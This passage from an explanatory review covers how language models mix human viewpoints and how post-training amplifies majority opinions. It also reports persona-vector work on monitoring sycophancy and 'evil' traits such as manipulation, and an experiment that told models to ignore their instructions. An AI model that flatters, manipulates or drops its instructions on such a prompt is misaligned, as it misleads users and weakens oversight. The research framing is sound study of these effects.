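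Kang and colleagues also conclude from the mixture formula that a short list of traits, such as "a 45-year-old nurse from Ohio", fits a huge number of possible people. Two runs with that prompt can produce two nurses who disagree about marijuana, and both outputs are correct because both nurses fit the description. To keep a simulated person consistent, the user has to add each newly revealed trait to the context, or start from a long life story or samples of one real person's conversation.

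### Letting a tuned model choose

Base models sometimes write text that strays from the topic or the speaker's goal. Kang and colleagues therefore propose a tandem model, in which the base model writes several candidate messages and a tuned model picks one, which it must copy word for word. This keeps the assistant's style out of the text.

With Mistral-Small-24B as the base model and Qwen3-14B as the selector, the tandem scored 0.93 on Reddit and 0.97 and 0.94 on the two sets of chats, close to the base model alone. On the booking enquiries it scored 0.87, well above the base model's 0.67. But that improvement depended on the base model. When the same selector was paired with Qwen3-14B's own base model, the tandem scored 0.40 on those enquiries, below the 0.71 that base model scored alone.

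A selector that cannot rewrite messages can still change how often each viewpoint appears. Suppose the base model calls for a marijuana ban in 10 per cent of its messages and writes eight candidates each time. In 57 per cent of cases, at least one candidate will call for a ban. A selector that always prefers such a message would therefore raise the view from 10 to 57 per cent of the output. One that always avoids it would remove the view almost entirely, because it would choose such a message only when all eight candidates called for a ban. Kang and colleagues did not measure opinions, but their diversity scores show some narrowing. On Reddit, the number of distinct replies fell from 6.2 with Mistral's base model alone to 5.4 with the tandem. Anyone using a tandem to represent viewpoints would need to compare each view's share before and after selection.

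### Personas inside the network

The evidence from conversations concerns only what models write. Other researchers have looked for personas in a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as it processes text. If a trait corresponds to a consistent direction in these numbers, researchers can measure how strongly the trait is present and add or subtract the direction to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

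Runjin Chen and colleagues did this in 2025 for traits such as sycophancy, and called the directions persona vectors. The news summary *Toward Steering LLM Personality* says their method can identify, monitor and control traits that models develop during fine-tuning. According to Marks and colleagues, adding a vector induces the matching behaviour, and the vectors also respond to prompts, examples in the conversation and further training. The "evil" vector also breaks down into finer components, such as insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories, which are active when the model processes pretraining text on those themes. This fits the idea that training an assistant reuses characters the model already learned from people's writing.

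In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instructed three open models, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, to play 275 roles, including consultant, bartender, zealot and ghost. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under five different prompts, giving 1,200 answers. The researchers averaged each model's activations for each role and looked for the main ways the averages differed. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 dimensions captured 70 per cent of the variation among roles.

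The largest dimension was nearly the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and other theatrical characters lay at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants lay at the other, with the default assistant almost at that extreme. Lu and colleagues defined an "assistant axis" as the difference between the default assistant and the average of the other roles. When they pushed the activations away from the assistant's end, the models were more likely to stop claiming to be an AI and to speak fully as another character.

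One test of whether this structure dates from pretraining passed the tuned Gemma model's answers through the base version of Gemma and repeated the analysis. The dimensions were nearly identical, which is good evidence that the base model already distinguishes these characters when it reads their answers. The test is weaker evidence about what the base model would write, because the tuned model had written all the text.

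The roles are also mostly occupations, temperaments and mythical beings, and few are defined by a position on a disputed question. A model could distinguish a bartender from a ghost clearly and still distinguish poorly between two bartenders who vote for different parties. None of this work shows that models represent political or moral viewpoints as distinctly as they represent characters.

### Is a persona a real unit?

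We can write any probability distribution as a weighted sum of other distributions, so the mixture formula is true of every model and we can't use it to answer this question. The substantive claim is that something inside the network works like the weights p(z | context), and that the components resemble people.

Andreas's toy model meets both conditions because three types of writer produced its training data. The evidence for large models is partial. Lu and colleagues found persona dimensions that account for 19 to 34 per cent of the variation in activations on ordinary assistant replies, and they suggest that the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the reply. Marks and colleagues add that interpretability methods may most easily detect whatever a model has reused from pretraining, which would make personas look more important than they are.

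In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed one attribute at a time in a description of a person, such as tolerance for risk, and measured how much the change shifted a model's choice between two answers. They tested 57 attributes in seven pairs of open models, each pair consisting of a model before and after a stage of post-training. Multiplying the base model's shifts by a single number predicted the tuned model's shifts fairly well, with a score of 0.62 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no shift. Much of a tuned model's response to a persona therefore seems to come from pretraining, as one would expect from the persona selection model.

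Shifts taken from a different model predicted less well, with a median score of 0.47. Within one model, Zhou and colleagues found that rewording the prompt changed the pattern enough that relearning it worked better than reusing the old one. These results fit better with personas that are partly shared and partly assembled from the words in the prompt. If "a cautious person" were a fixed unit inside every model, the choice of model and the wording should matter less.

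Some of what models write doesn't sound like any speaker. Andreas quotes a model that wrote "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died" and then added that she always made it for the narrator as a child. No coherent author would write both sentences. Kang and colleagues report the opposite problem, that models have too much knowledge. A model trained on Wikipedia has difficulty writing as someone who hasn't read it, so a simulated teenager may make too few of a teenager's mistakes. Predicting text can also require more than imitating its author. A reporter copies down an election result, but a model predicting the report must work out or guess that result.

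In one experiment on the effects of post-training, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose between a harmless probability exercise and a request for help with poisoning a city's water. Continuing the message after the words "it came up", the model wrote "heads", which meant the harmless task, 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model typically gave each side about 50 per cent. The assistant's preferences affected the result even though the tuned model was writing the user's words. A tuned model that voices a prohibitionist may likewise let the assistant's preferences influence what the prohibitionist says.

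The persona account is therefore best treated as an approximation that works better for base models than for tuned ones. It predicts that context can bring out views that rarely appear by default, and the experiments support this. It gives less assurance that the resulting speaker accurately represents any real person.

### Whose speakers are in the mixture

The weights in the mixture come from the training text and reflect all of its distortions. A group that makes up 60 per cent of the population but writes 27 per cent of the documents has a starting weight of 0.27. Kang and colleagues assume a representative corpus when they derive the match between a base model and human speech, and they acknowledge that web text is not representative.

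Context can correct a low weight. A few characteristic phrases can raise a speaker's weight from 0.27 to 0.9, so a group's small share of the data need not prevent a user from getting its view. But context changes only p(z | context), not the other term in the formula, p(text | context, z), which is the model's estimate of how that speaker talks and what that speaker thinks. Where imitators wrote much of the text in a group's dialect, as seems to be the case for African American Language in C4, a prompt in that dialect also raises the imitators' weight.

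A similar problem affects people whose opponents write about them more than they write about themselves. Most text that begins "As someone who wants marijuana banned, I think" might come from prohibitionists or from people making fun of them. We can only tell which group the model is imitating by comparing its response to that prompt with what real prohibitionists say.

Kang and colleagues leave open which groups the mixture over- or under-represents. They suggest developers might fill the gaps by choosing training text more deliberately or by light further training, provided the extra training doesn't bring back the uniformity of tuned models. Adding text about chosen personas during pretraining is one version of this idea.

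## How post-training favours the majority view

A base model that writes letters calling for a marijuana ban 10 per cent of the time may almost never do so after post-training, even if its developers didn't mean to remove that view. Post-training favours the answers that raters prefer, and its usual methods can make the model give those answers almost every time, even when raters prefer them only modestly.

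### Opinion polls for language models

Researchers first measured this by giving opinion polls to models. For *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys of Americans, along with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models of the time differed from the American public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Base models came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while OpenAI's models tuned on human feedback came closer to liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. The tuned models also gave much less varied answers than the public, often putting more than 99 per cent of the probability on one opinion.

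Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, which draws on Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. By default, the model they tested gave answers closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Asking it for another country's perspective moved its answers towards that country's, but the answers sometimes reflected stereotypes. Translating the questions into another language did not reliably bring the answers closer to those of its speakers.

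The models in those studies are long out of date, but later models' answers also lack variety. In 2026 Jang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 100 OpinionQA questions, and in 57 per cent of the persona-question pairs they checked, the model gave the same answer all 50 times.

### How a small majority of raters becomes a large one

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare two answers and pick the better one. Suppose that answer X argues for full legalisation of marijuana and answer Y for medical use only, and that 60 raters in a hundred prefer X. Developers pool the choices, usually without recording who made each one, and fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score r. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, links the scores to the choices:

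P(X preferred to Y) = e^r(X) / (e^r(X) + e^r(Y))

This probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Fitting the gap uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, so the best-fitting gap makes the probability equal to the observed 0.6. This requires e^gap = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The reward model still represents the minority view at this stage, because it correctly predicts that 40 per cent of raters will choose Y.

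The loss comes in the next step, when developers train the language model to earn a high average reward. With no other constraint, the best strategy is to give X every time, because X scores higher. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that a 51 to 49 split among raters would have the same result. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, called the reference model:

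average reward − β × KL(model ‖ reference)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model under this objective gives each answer y the probability

π(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability for the answer and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This follows from rearranging the objective into β ln Z minus β times the divergence between the model and the distribution above. The divergence is never negative, so the objective is largest when the two are identical.

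For our two answers, the odds of X against Y equal their starting odds multiplied by 1.5 to the power 1/β. If the reference model gives X and Y equally often and β is 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and X makes up 98 per cent of the answers. If β is 1, X makes up 60 per cent, the same as its share among raters. The table shows X's share of the answers for several splits among raters, all with equal starting odds.

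| Raters who prefer X | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |

Setting β to 1 does not solve the problem in general. Xiao and colleagues show that it preserves the raters' shares only when the reference model gives all the answers equally often, which no real model does. If the reference model gives X 90 per cent of the time, setting β to 1 produces 93 per cent X and 7 per cent Y. With β at 0.1, Y appears about once in 500 answers, although 40 per cent of raters prefer it. Y is in the minority both in the pretraining text and among the raters, and the formula multiplies the two disadvantages.

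Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which a minority preference practically disappears. They sampled pairs of responses from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that the reference model usually gave one response in the pair nearly all the probability. They suspect that length is part of the reason, since a response's probability shrinks with every token. Their result is therefore weaker evidence about viewpoints than about particular texts. Thousands of different texts can argue for medical use only, and any one of them may be very improbable even if the view is common.

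Their remedy replaces the penalty with a bonus for variety, so that the best model gives each answer with probability proportional to e^r(y). X then gets 60 per cent whatever the starting odds. Applying the bonus to all responses made OPT-1.3B write gibberish, because it also rewards the vast number of meaningless texts. A modified version, which applies the bonus only to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference model, reduced the divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's by 29 per cent for Llama and 41 per cent for OPT. Even a perfect match would reproduce the split of opinion among the raters, which may differ from the public's.

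### What pooled ratings leave out

A 60 to 40 split produces the same reward gap whether all hundred raters lean slightly towards X or 60 always choose X and 40 always choose Y. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They prove that, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of voters who prefer it to each alternative.

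The option with the highest Borda count is not always the majority's favourite. Imagine that a hundred raters compare answers calling for full legalisation, medical use only and a ban:

- 60 raters put legalisation first, medical use second and a ban last.
- 30 put medical use first, a ban second and legalisation last.
- 10 put a ban first, medical use second and legalisation last.

Legalisation wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with each alternative, so its score is 0.60. Medical use wins 40 per cent against legalisation and 90 per cent against a ban, so its score is 0.65. A ban scores 0.25. Medical use therefore gets the highest reward, although 60 per cent of raters prefer legalisation to it. With β at 0.1 and equal starting odds, the trained model would argue for medical use in about 81 per cent of its answers, for legalisation in 19 per cent, and almost never for a ban. Pooled ratings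 can thus favour a compromise over the majority view, but the least popular view almost disappears from the answers whichever of the two is favoured.

The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If 11 of the 60 supporters of legalisation falsely ranked a ban above medical use, the score for medical use would fall to 0.595 and legalisation would win.

Training on comparisons also loses information about how strongly people hold their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose that 80 per cent of users lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grants and 20 per cent gain 10 points. Mentioning the grants then brings an average gain of 1.2 points, but four in five raters vote against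 it, so training discourages it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. The learned reward ranks answers by average benefit when raters differ only by random noise of the same kind for every answer, but political disagreements rarely meet that condition.

They propose that a reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. One version of the method attributed 11 per cent of the variation in scores to hidden context when trained on the helpfulness ratings, 23 per cent when trained on the harmlessness ratings, and 47 per cent when trained on both. Developers could use this measure to find questions on which raters disagree. Some later proposals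 learn separate rewards for different groups, and others use a max-min objective, which trains for the group the model serves worst.

### The advantage of familiar answers

Raters may also prefer an answer simply because it sounds familiar. To test this, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, took 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to find the response that a base model considered more likely more helpful. Zhang and colleagues describe this with a reward that has two parts:

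r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

Here r_true is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the preference for typical text. Putting this reward into the formula for the best model raises π_ref to the power 1 + α/β. Suppose three views are equally good and the base model gives them 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time. If α and β are both 0.1, the exponent is 2, so the shares are squared and, after rescaling, become 78, 20 and 2 per cent. The rarest view loses about four-fifths of its share, although no rater thinks it is worse.

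Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. They used average likelihood per token, so the estimates are better evidence that the bias exists than of its effect on whole answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that such biases persist as the amount of preference data grows.

Rewards cannot explain all of the narrowing, because some of it appears before developers use any. Jang and colleagues had OLMo-2 choose among options with stated probabilities and measured how far its choices were from those probabilities. The average total variation distance was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after training on preferences, and 0.44 after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. For Mistral-7B, whose developers describe only supervised fine-tuning, the distance rose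 from 0.20 to 0.45. More training does not by itself cause the narrowing, since a version of Qwen2.5 with trillions of extra tokens of ordinary pretraining did slightly better than its base model.

In GPT-4o, the concentration was too strong for random sampling to undo. Raising a model's temperature flattens its probabilities before sampling, but on some tasks a 70 to 30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, and the maximum available was 2.

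*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* disputes that supervised fine-tuning necessarily causes mode collapse, in which a model concentrates on one or a few of many possible answers. In its experiments, the direction of the error depended on the model and the data, and some models were too varied before fine-tuning brought them closer to the target. This result is compatible with findings of mode collapse because supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, so it pulls a model towards the proportions of answers in its examples. If the examples contain one polished answer to each question, the model learns to give one polished answer. Jang and colleagues also tested random choices between labelled options, which are very different from opinions about drug policy.

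### A controlled test with two groups' opinions

To measure how post-training changes a mixture of opinions, researchers need to control the mixture. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) selected OpinionQA questions on which the most common answers of two groups fell on opposite sides of the scale. They used 200 questions that divide Democrats from Republicans, 156 that divide university graduates from people with at most a high-school education, and 104 that divide evangelical Protestants from everyone else. They rewrote half of the questions in 25 ways each for training and kept the other half out of training.

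For each pair of groups they built eleven training sets, in which the first group's answer was the correct one in 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 per cent of the examples. They trained three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B, with combinations of three methods:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model to produce the chosen group's answer.
- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** shows the model both groups' answers and trains it to prefer the chosen one, without a separate reward model. The β in these runs was 0.1.
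- **Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO)** has the model write eight answers to a question, then reinforces those with above-average rewards. Here an answer earned a reward if it matched the group drawn for that question.

Every model had supervised fine-tuning first. Some then had DPO, GRPO, or both in either order, which makes five training paths. All stages before the last used an even mixture.

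The researchers then counted how often each model's most likely answer matched each group's. If 70 per cent of the training examples favoured Democrats and the model matched Democrats on 85 per cent of the questions where it matched either party, the amplification is 15 points. The table gives averages over the three models and three pairs of groups. A model that always matched the larger group would score 25 points.

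| Training path | Questions covered in training | Questions not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| Fine-tuning, GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

On covered questions, the larger group's answers gained weight in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, groups and path. On new questions, the models still moved towards the larger group, but by less than would be expected from the mixture. The amplification on covered questions persisted when Liu and colleagues mixed in general training data, changed the random seed, or started from already post-trained models.

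Part of the amplification comes from the scoring, which counts only the model's most likely answer. A model that had learned a 60 to 40 mixture perfectly would give the larger group's answer a probability of 0.6 on every question, so it would count as siding with that group every time. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with full probabilities. Amplification shrank on every post-training path, most of all after supervised fine-tuning alone, but did not disappear.

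The second score has a similar weakness. It measures whether a model is closer to one group's real distribution of answers than to the other's. If 55 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans answer yes to a question, a model that answers yes 60 per cent of the time, exactly as its training set did, gets the maximum score for agreeing with Democrats. Many of the party questions divide the two groups only slightly, so some of the remaining amplification could appear even in a model that reproduced its training mixture exactly. The comparison between paths is more informative than the absolute figures, though Liu and colleagues warn that the choice of score can also change how the paths rank.

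The two paths ending in GRPO amplified the majority view only weakly, which is surprising because these runs had no penalty for moving away from the reference model. Without that penalty, a model trained to maximise average reward should always have sided with the larger group. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning stalled. If the model picks the same option in all eight answers to a question, the rewards hardly differ and it has almost nothing to learn from. DPO had already made the models very confident, so adding GRPO after it changed little. The path with the least amplification was also among the least responsive to its training data. On an even mixture, its answers were more concentrated on single options than those of any other path.

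When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, each party's share of the answers stayed close to its share of the training data. A model trained on 70 per cent Democratic answers sided with Democrats on roughly 70 per cent of the questions. But the researchers had the models write the most likely reasoning each time, so the answer to any given question never changed. A thousand users who asked about marijuana would all get the same party's answer, and the other party's answers would appear only on other questions.

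### Why a lean is hard to undo

A developer who finds that a model favours one group might train it further on balanced data. Liu and colleagues tried this with eleven versions of Llama that earlier fine-tuning had made anywhere from completely Republican to almost completely Democratic. A second round of supervised fine-tuning brought every version back to equal agreement when the new mixture was somewhere between 40 and 60 per cent Democratic.

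DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they started. The formula for the best model predicts this, because DPO has the same optimum and uses the starting model as the reference. When each answer wins half of the comparisons, the reward gap is zero and the odds don't change, so a model that favours one side by 99 to 1 continues to do so. In theory, with β at 0.1, the opposing answers would need to win 61 per cent of the comparisons to make the odds even. In practice, a model first trained only on Republican answers became neutral when 70 per cent of the DPO examples favoured Democratic ones.

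GRPO did even less for the same model, which stayed Republican on every mixture, including one that rewarded only Democratic answers. A model can't earn the reward for Democratic answers if it never writes one. Across the three base models, combining DPO and GRPO generally preserved a lean most strongly. With DPO followed by GRPO, no mixture restored equal agreement for 4 of the 11 Llama versions, 5 of the Qwen versions and 8 of the OLMo versions.

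Further training can change a model's political lean without fully removing the earlier one. Liu and colleagues took Llama models that favoured Democrats after two stages of training and told them to ignore their instructions and give the Republican answer. Those that had been neutral after the first stage switched on 39 per cent of the questions where they had given the Democratic answer, compared with 14 per cent for those that had favoured Democrats from the start.

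A lean can also pass from one model to another, because developers often train small models on a larger one's answers. When Liu and colleagues trained small models on a larger model's answers to common-sense, general-knowledge and mathematics questions, the small models picked up the larger one's political, educational or religious lean, even though the training data contained no opinion questions.

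### Repetition outside opinion polls

Most people ask chatbots open-ended questions, not multiple-choice ones. In *Artificial Hivemind*, the study behind KQED's report, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real conversations and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models. They converted each response into numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the responses were, with 1 as the highest similarity. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's 50 responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Asking several companies' chatbots may therefore add less variety than a user expects.

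They also asked 25 people to judge each of many responses. Reward models matched human ratings less well on responses that divided the raters, even when the responses were of similar overall quality. A reward model trained on pooled ratings gives each response a single score, which cannot show that half the raters love the response and half dislike it.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the similarity figures lack a proper comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, which is naturally very low. Schaeffer and colleagues instead examined pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, and 20 to 32 per cent of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8. The original same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some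 repetition remains, but nobody has measured how similar a matched set of human responses would be.

Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the study's best-known example, in which models asked for a metaphor about time seemed to divide between "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In 750 responses from 15 newer models, 80.5 per cent used a river and 13.6 per cent a weaver, and many rarer images also appeared. The river's share was 90.2 per cent in responses supplied by the original researchers. They therefore dispute that the responses form two clusters, but not that one answer dominates. Neither study isolates post-training as the cause, which would require comparing each model with its own base version.

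Prompting can still recover some of the missing variety. In verbalized sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, the user asks a model for several responses together with their probabilities. In creative writing, the responses were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from an ordinary request, and the method recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. The gain may not depend on asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with simply asking for all the answers to a question. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93 per cent of the possibilities with the simple request and 87 per cent when also asked for probabilities, while a small Llama model did about equally well both ways. With either prompt, the models could produce rarer answers that they seldom gave by default.

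### Variety inside a longer answer

Measures that compare one reply with another can miss variety within each reply. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue that this explains much of the apparent loss of diversity after post-training. They found little evidence that post-training suppressed useful information. It removed irrelevant and unhelpful material and made answers longer, and one long answer often covered what the base model had spread over several replies.

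Suppose a base model gives ten people ten different short replies about marijuana, each arguing for one policy, and a tuned model gives all ten the same long reply describing three policies. A similarity score would show a collapse in diversity after tuning, but each person reading the tuned model's reply sees three positions instead of one. In Sorensen and colleagues' terms, the model has lost distributional pluralism and gained Overton pluralism.

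This defence works only when the answer has room for several views. The models in Liu and colleagues' experiments had to choose one option, and a user who asks for a letter to a newspaper wants it to take one side. Even a long answer can list a dozen useful facts about marijuana and leave out the case for a ban. If every user gets much the same answer, none of them sees that case.

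## Prompting one model to answer as different people

One model can argue for several viewpoints without further training if the prompt tells it what kind of person to answer as. For example, a user who wants the case for a marijuana ban can tell the model to answer as a retired sheriff or a worried parent. Researchers use such persona prompts to simulate survey respondents, and companies sell simulated users for testing products, as Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) note in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. A persona prompt usually changes what a model writes, but it is much harder to show that the new answers resemble those of the people described.

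### From a label to a person's own words

The shortest persona prompt is a demographic label. Grief-Albert and colleagues had base models continue an interview fragment by writing the reply of a participant who has said "I am a Democrat" and is then asked a survey question. They told post-trained models to respond as a person with that attribute. One prompt in *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) describes the model as "an average human being born in" a particular country.

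A list of traits is more specific, and can combine age, income and religion or describe a person's values. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) turns the answers of real participants in the World Values Survey into descriptions, prompts a model with each one, and averages the resulting probabilities. More information about people does not always help much. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026), the average total variation distance from the real answers was about 0.18 whether personas were generated from 20, 40 or 60 per cent of the questions in an American survey, and 0.16 when they were generated from 80 per cent.

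*Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2024) uses life stories instead. Its method, Anthology, starts by having a base model answer "Tell me about yourself" roughly 10,000 times. In one answer, a narrator over 60 remembers going to school hungry and having a mother who spent the grocery money on roses. Such a story suggests much about its narrator that a list of traits would leave out.

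The stories often leave out facts such as age and education, so the researchers ask the model about each narrator several times and record how often it gives each answer. They then match each real respondent to the story that fits best. If a narrator has an 80 per cent chance of being over 65 and a 50 per cent chance of having a degree, the story scores 0.4 as a match for a graduate over 65. Finally, the researchers give the model the chosen story, with the respondent's traits added, and have it answer the survey.

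The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the real answers to three Pew surveys. Lower is better. The last row compares random halves of the real respondents with each other.

| Model | Prompt | Food and medicine | Politics | AI and human enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | Short biography | 0.254 | 0.348 | 0.296 |
| Llama-3-70B | Questions and answers about traits | 0.238 | 0.371 | 0.327 |
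| Llama-3-70B | Matched life story | 0.227 | 0.313 | 0.288 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | Short biography | 0.260 | 0.359 | 0.237 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | Questions and answers about traits | 0.347 | 0.429 | 0.395 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | Matched life story | 0.247 | 0.392 | 0.320 |
| Real people | None | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 |

With Llama, the life stories beat the better of the two shorter prompts by 3 to 10 per cent. With Mixtral, a short biography did better than a life story on two of the three surveys. Moon and colleagues report an improvement of up to 18 per cent, but that figure matches their comparison between well-matched stories and randomly assigned ones. They tested random stories only on the food and medicine survey, where these did worse than a short biography with both models.

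The most detailed prompts use a real person's own words. *AI Awareness* (2025) describes an experiment by Park and colleagues, who simulated more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. The simulations predicted participants' survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (2025) notes that imitation drifts when the model has less background. Interviews are expensive and raise privacy problems. *InterviewSim* (2026) draws on published interviews instead, and *Synthia* (2025) builds personas from people's posts on the social network Bluesky. The value of extra detail is still in dispute, and *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues that richer personas fail to reproduce individuals.

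### What a label leaves out

In the mixture formula, a label still covers many kinds of speaker. Conservative Republicans, for example, split 38, 43 and 19 per cent among three answers about marijuana law, so a model represents them only if it gives each answer at about the right rate.

Most people also differ from the typical member of their group on some issue. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) found that 44.5 per cent of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that demographic descriptions explain only a small part of the variation in answers, which limits how closely a prompt made of them can match a population.

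Adding the unusual opinion to the prompt does not fully solve the problem. Liu, Diab and Fried asked seven models from 2023 to write statements for people with one demographic trait and one stated opinion, such as a conservative who favours a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants. On political topics, 92.5 per cent of statements supported the stated opinion when it was typical of the group, compared with 75.9 per cent when it was unusual. For the conservative, a model could write about securing the border, although the prompt had specified the opposite view. Averaged over politics, race and gender, the gap was 9.7 percentage points. The size of the effect today is uncertain because these models are old, and GPT-3.5 already had no such gap on gender.

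### Testing whether a prompt brings the model closer

A researcher can measure how much a persona changes a model's answers separately from how closely the resulting answers match those of the real group. This requires three sets of answers: the real group's (G), the model's without the persona (M₀), and the model's with it (M₁).

movement = TV(M₀, M₁)

gain in fidelity = TV(G, M₀) − TV(G, M₁)

A positive gain means that the persona brought the model closer to the group. The gain cannot be larger than the movement, because total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, but a large movement can easily produce a negative gain. For example, the model that splits 60/30/10 on marijuana by default and 5/25/70 when asked to answer as a conservative Republican moves by 0.60, and its gain is −0.29. If it had moved only to 45/40/15, the movement and the gain would both have been 0.15, leaving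 it 0.07 from the real group.

If a model starts far from a group's views, a persona prompt can produce a positive gain and still do worse than random guessing. A model that always argues for full legalisation is 0.62 from conservative Republicans. A persona prompt that reduces this distance to 0.30 has a gain of 0.32, but choosing among the three answers at random would give a distance of 0.14. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) therefore compares real people's answers with those of the model with a persona, the model without one, and a random guesser.

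Zhou and colleagues tested whether a model that responds more strongly to personas also simulates people better. In six of eight comparisons between versions of the same model, the more responsive version predicted real groups' answers less well. That version was always the one with more training, so responsiveness itself may not be the cause. Much of the problem was overconfidence. When the researchers adjusted each model's temperature to fit human data, the more responsive version's disadvantage nearly disappeared.

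Adjusting the temperature could not correct the models' errors about which of two groups was more likely to give a particular answer. The models got this right in 57 to 70 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Two halves of the human sample agreed with each other 95 per cent of the time.

### Answering as individuals or estimating a group

Grief-Albert and colleagues distinguish "emulation", in which a model answers as one member of a group at a time, from "estimation", in which it directly states what percentage of the group would give each answer. They argue that studies of simulated opinion reach conflicting results partly because researchers confuse the two.

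The study compared three base models with their post-trained versions on the 59 Pew questions, under seven conditions: no description, Democrat, Republican, very liberal, very conservative, Protestant and upper-income. For emulation, each model wrote 100 free-form replies to each question, and another language model assigned the replies to the survey's options. Its assignments matched a human annotator's 74 per cent of the time, so the distances contain some error.

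In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the base model and the second is for the post-trained one. The last column shows the distances between the simulated groups divided by those between the real groups, so the correct value is 1.

| Model pair | Distance when answering as individuals | Distance when stating shares | Size of group differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.26 / 0.46 | 0.24 / 0.21 | 0.69 / 2.24 |
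| Olmo-3-7B | 0.25 / 0.37 | 0.28 / 0.29 | 0.66 / 2.01 |
| Olmo-3-32B | 0.27 / 0.43 | 0.22 / 0.19 | 0.70 / 2.06 |

When writing as individuals, the base models were closer to the real answers than the post-trained models in every condition. Differences between groups were about 70 per cent of their real size in the base models' answers and roughly twice their real size in the post-trained models' answers. The post-trained models were generally better at stating shares, though not in the 7B pair. Claude Opus 4.6, which had no base version for comparison, did best at this, with a distance of 0.14.

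When writing as individuals, the base models beat a guess of equal shares in only 11 of 21 cases, and none of them beat it for Republicans or for very conservative people. They did much better on Wasserstein distance, beating the guess in 20 of 21 cases, so their mistakes tended to fall on neighbouring answers.

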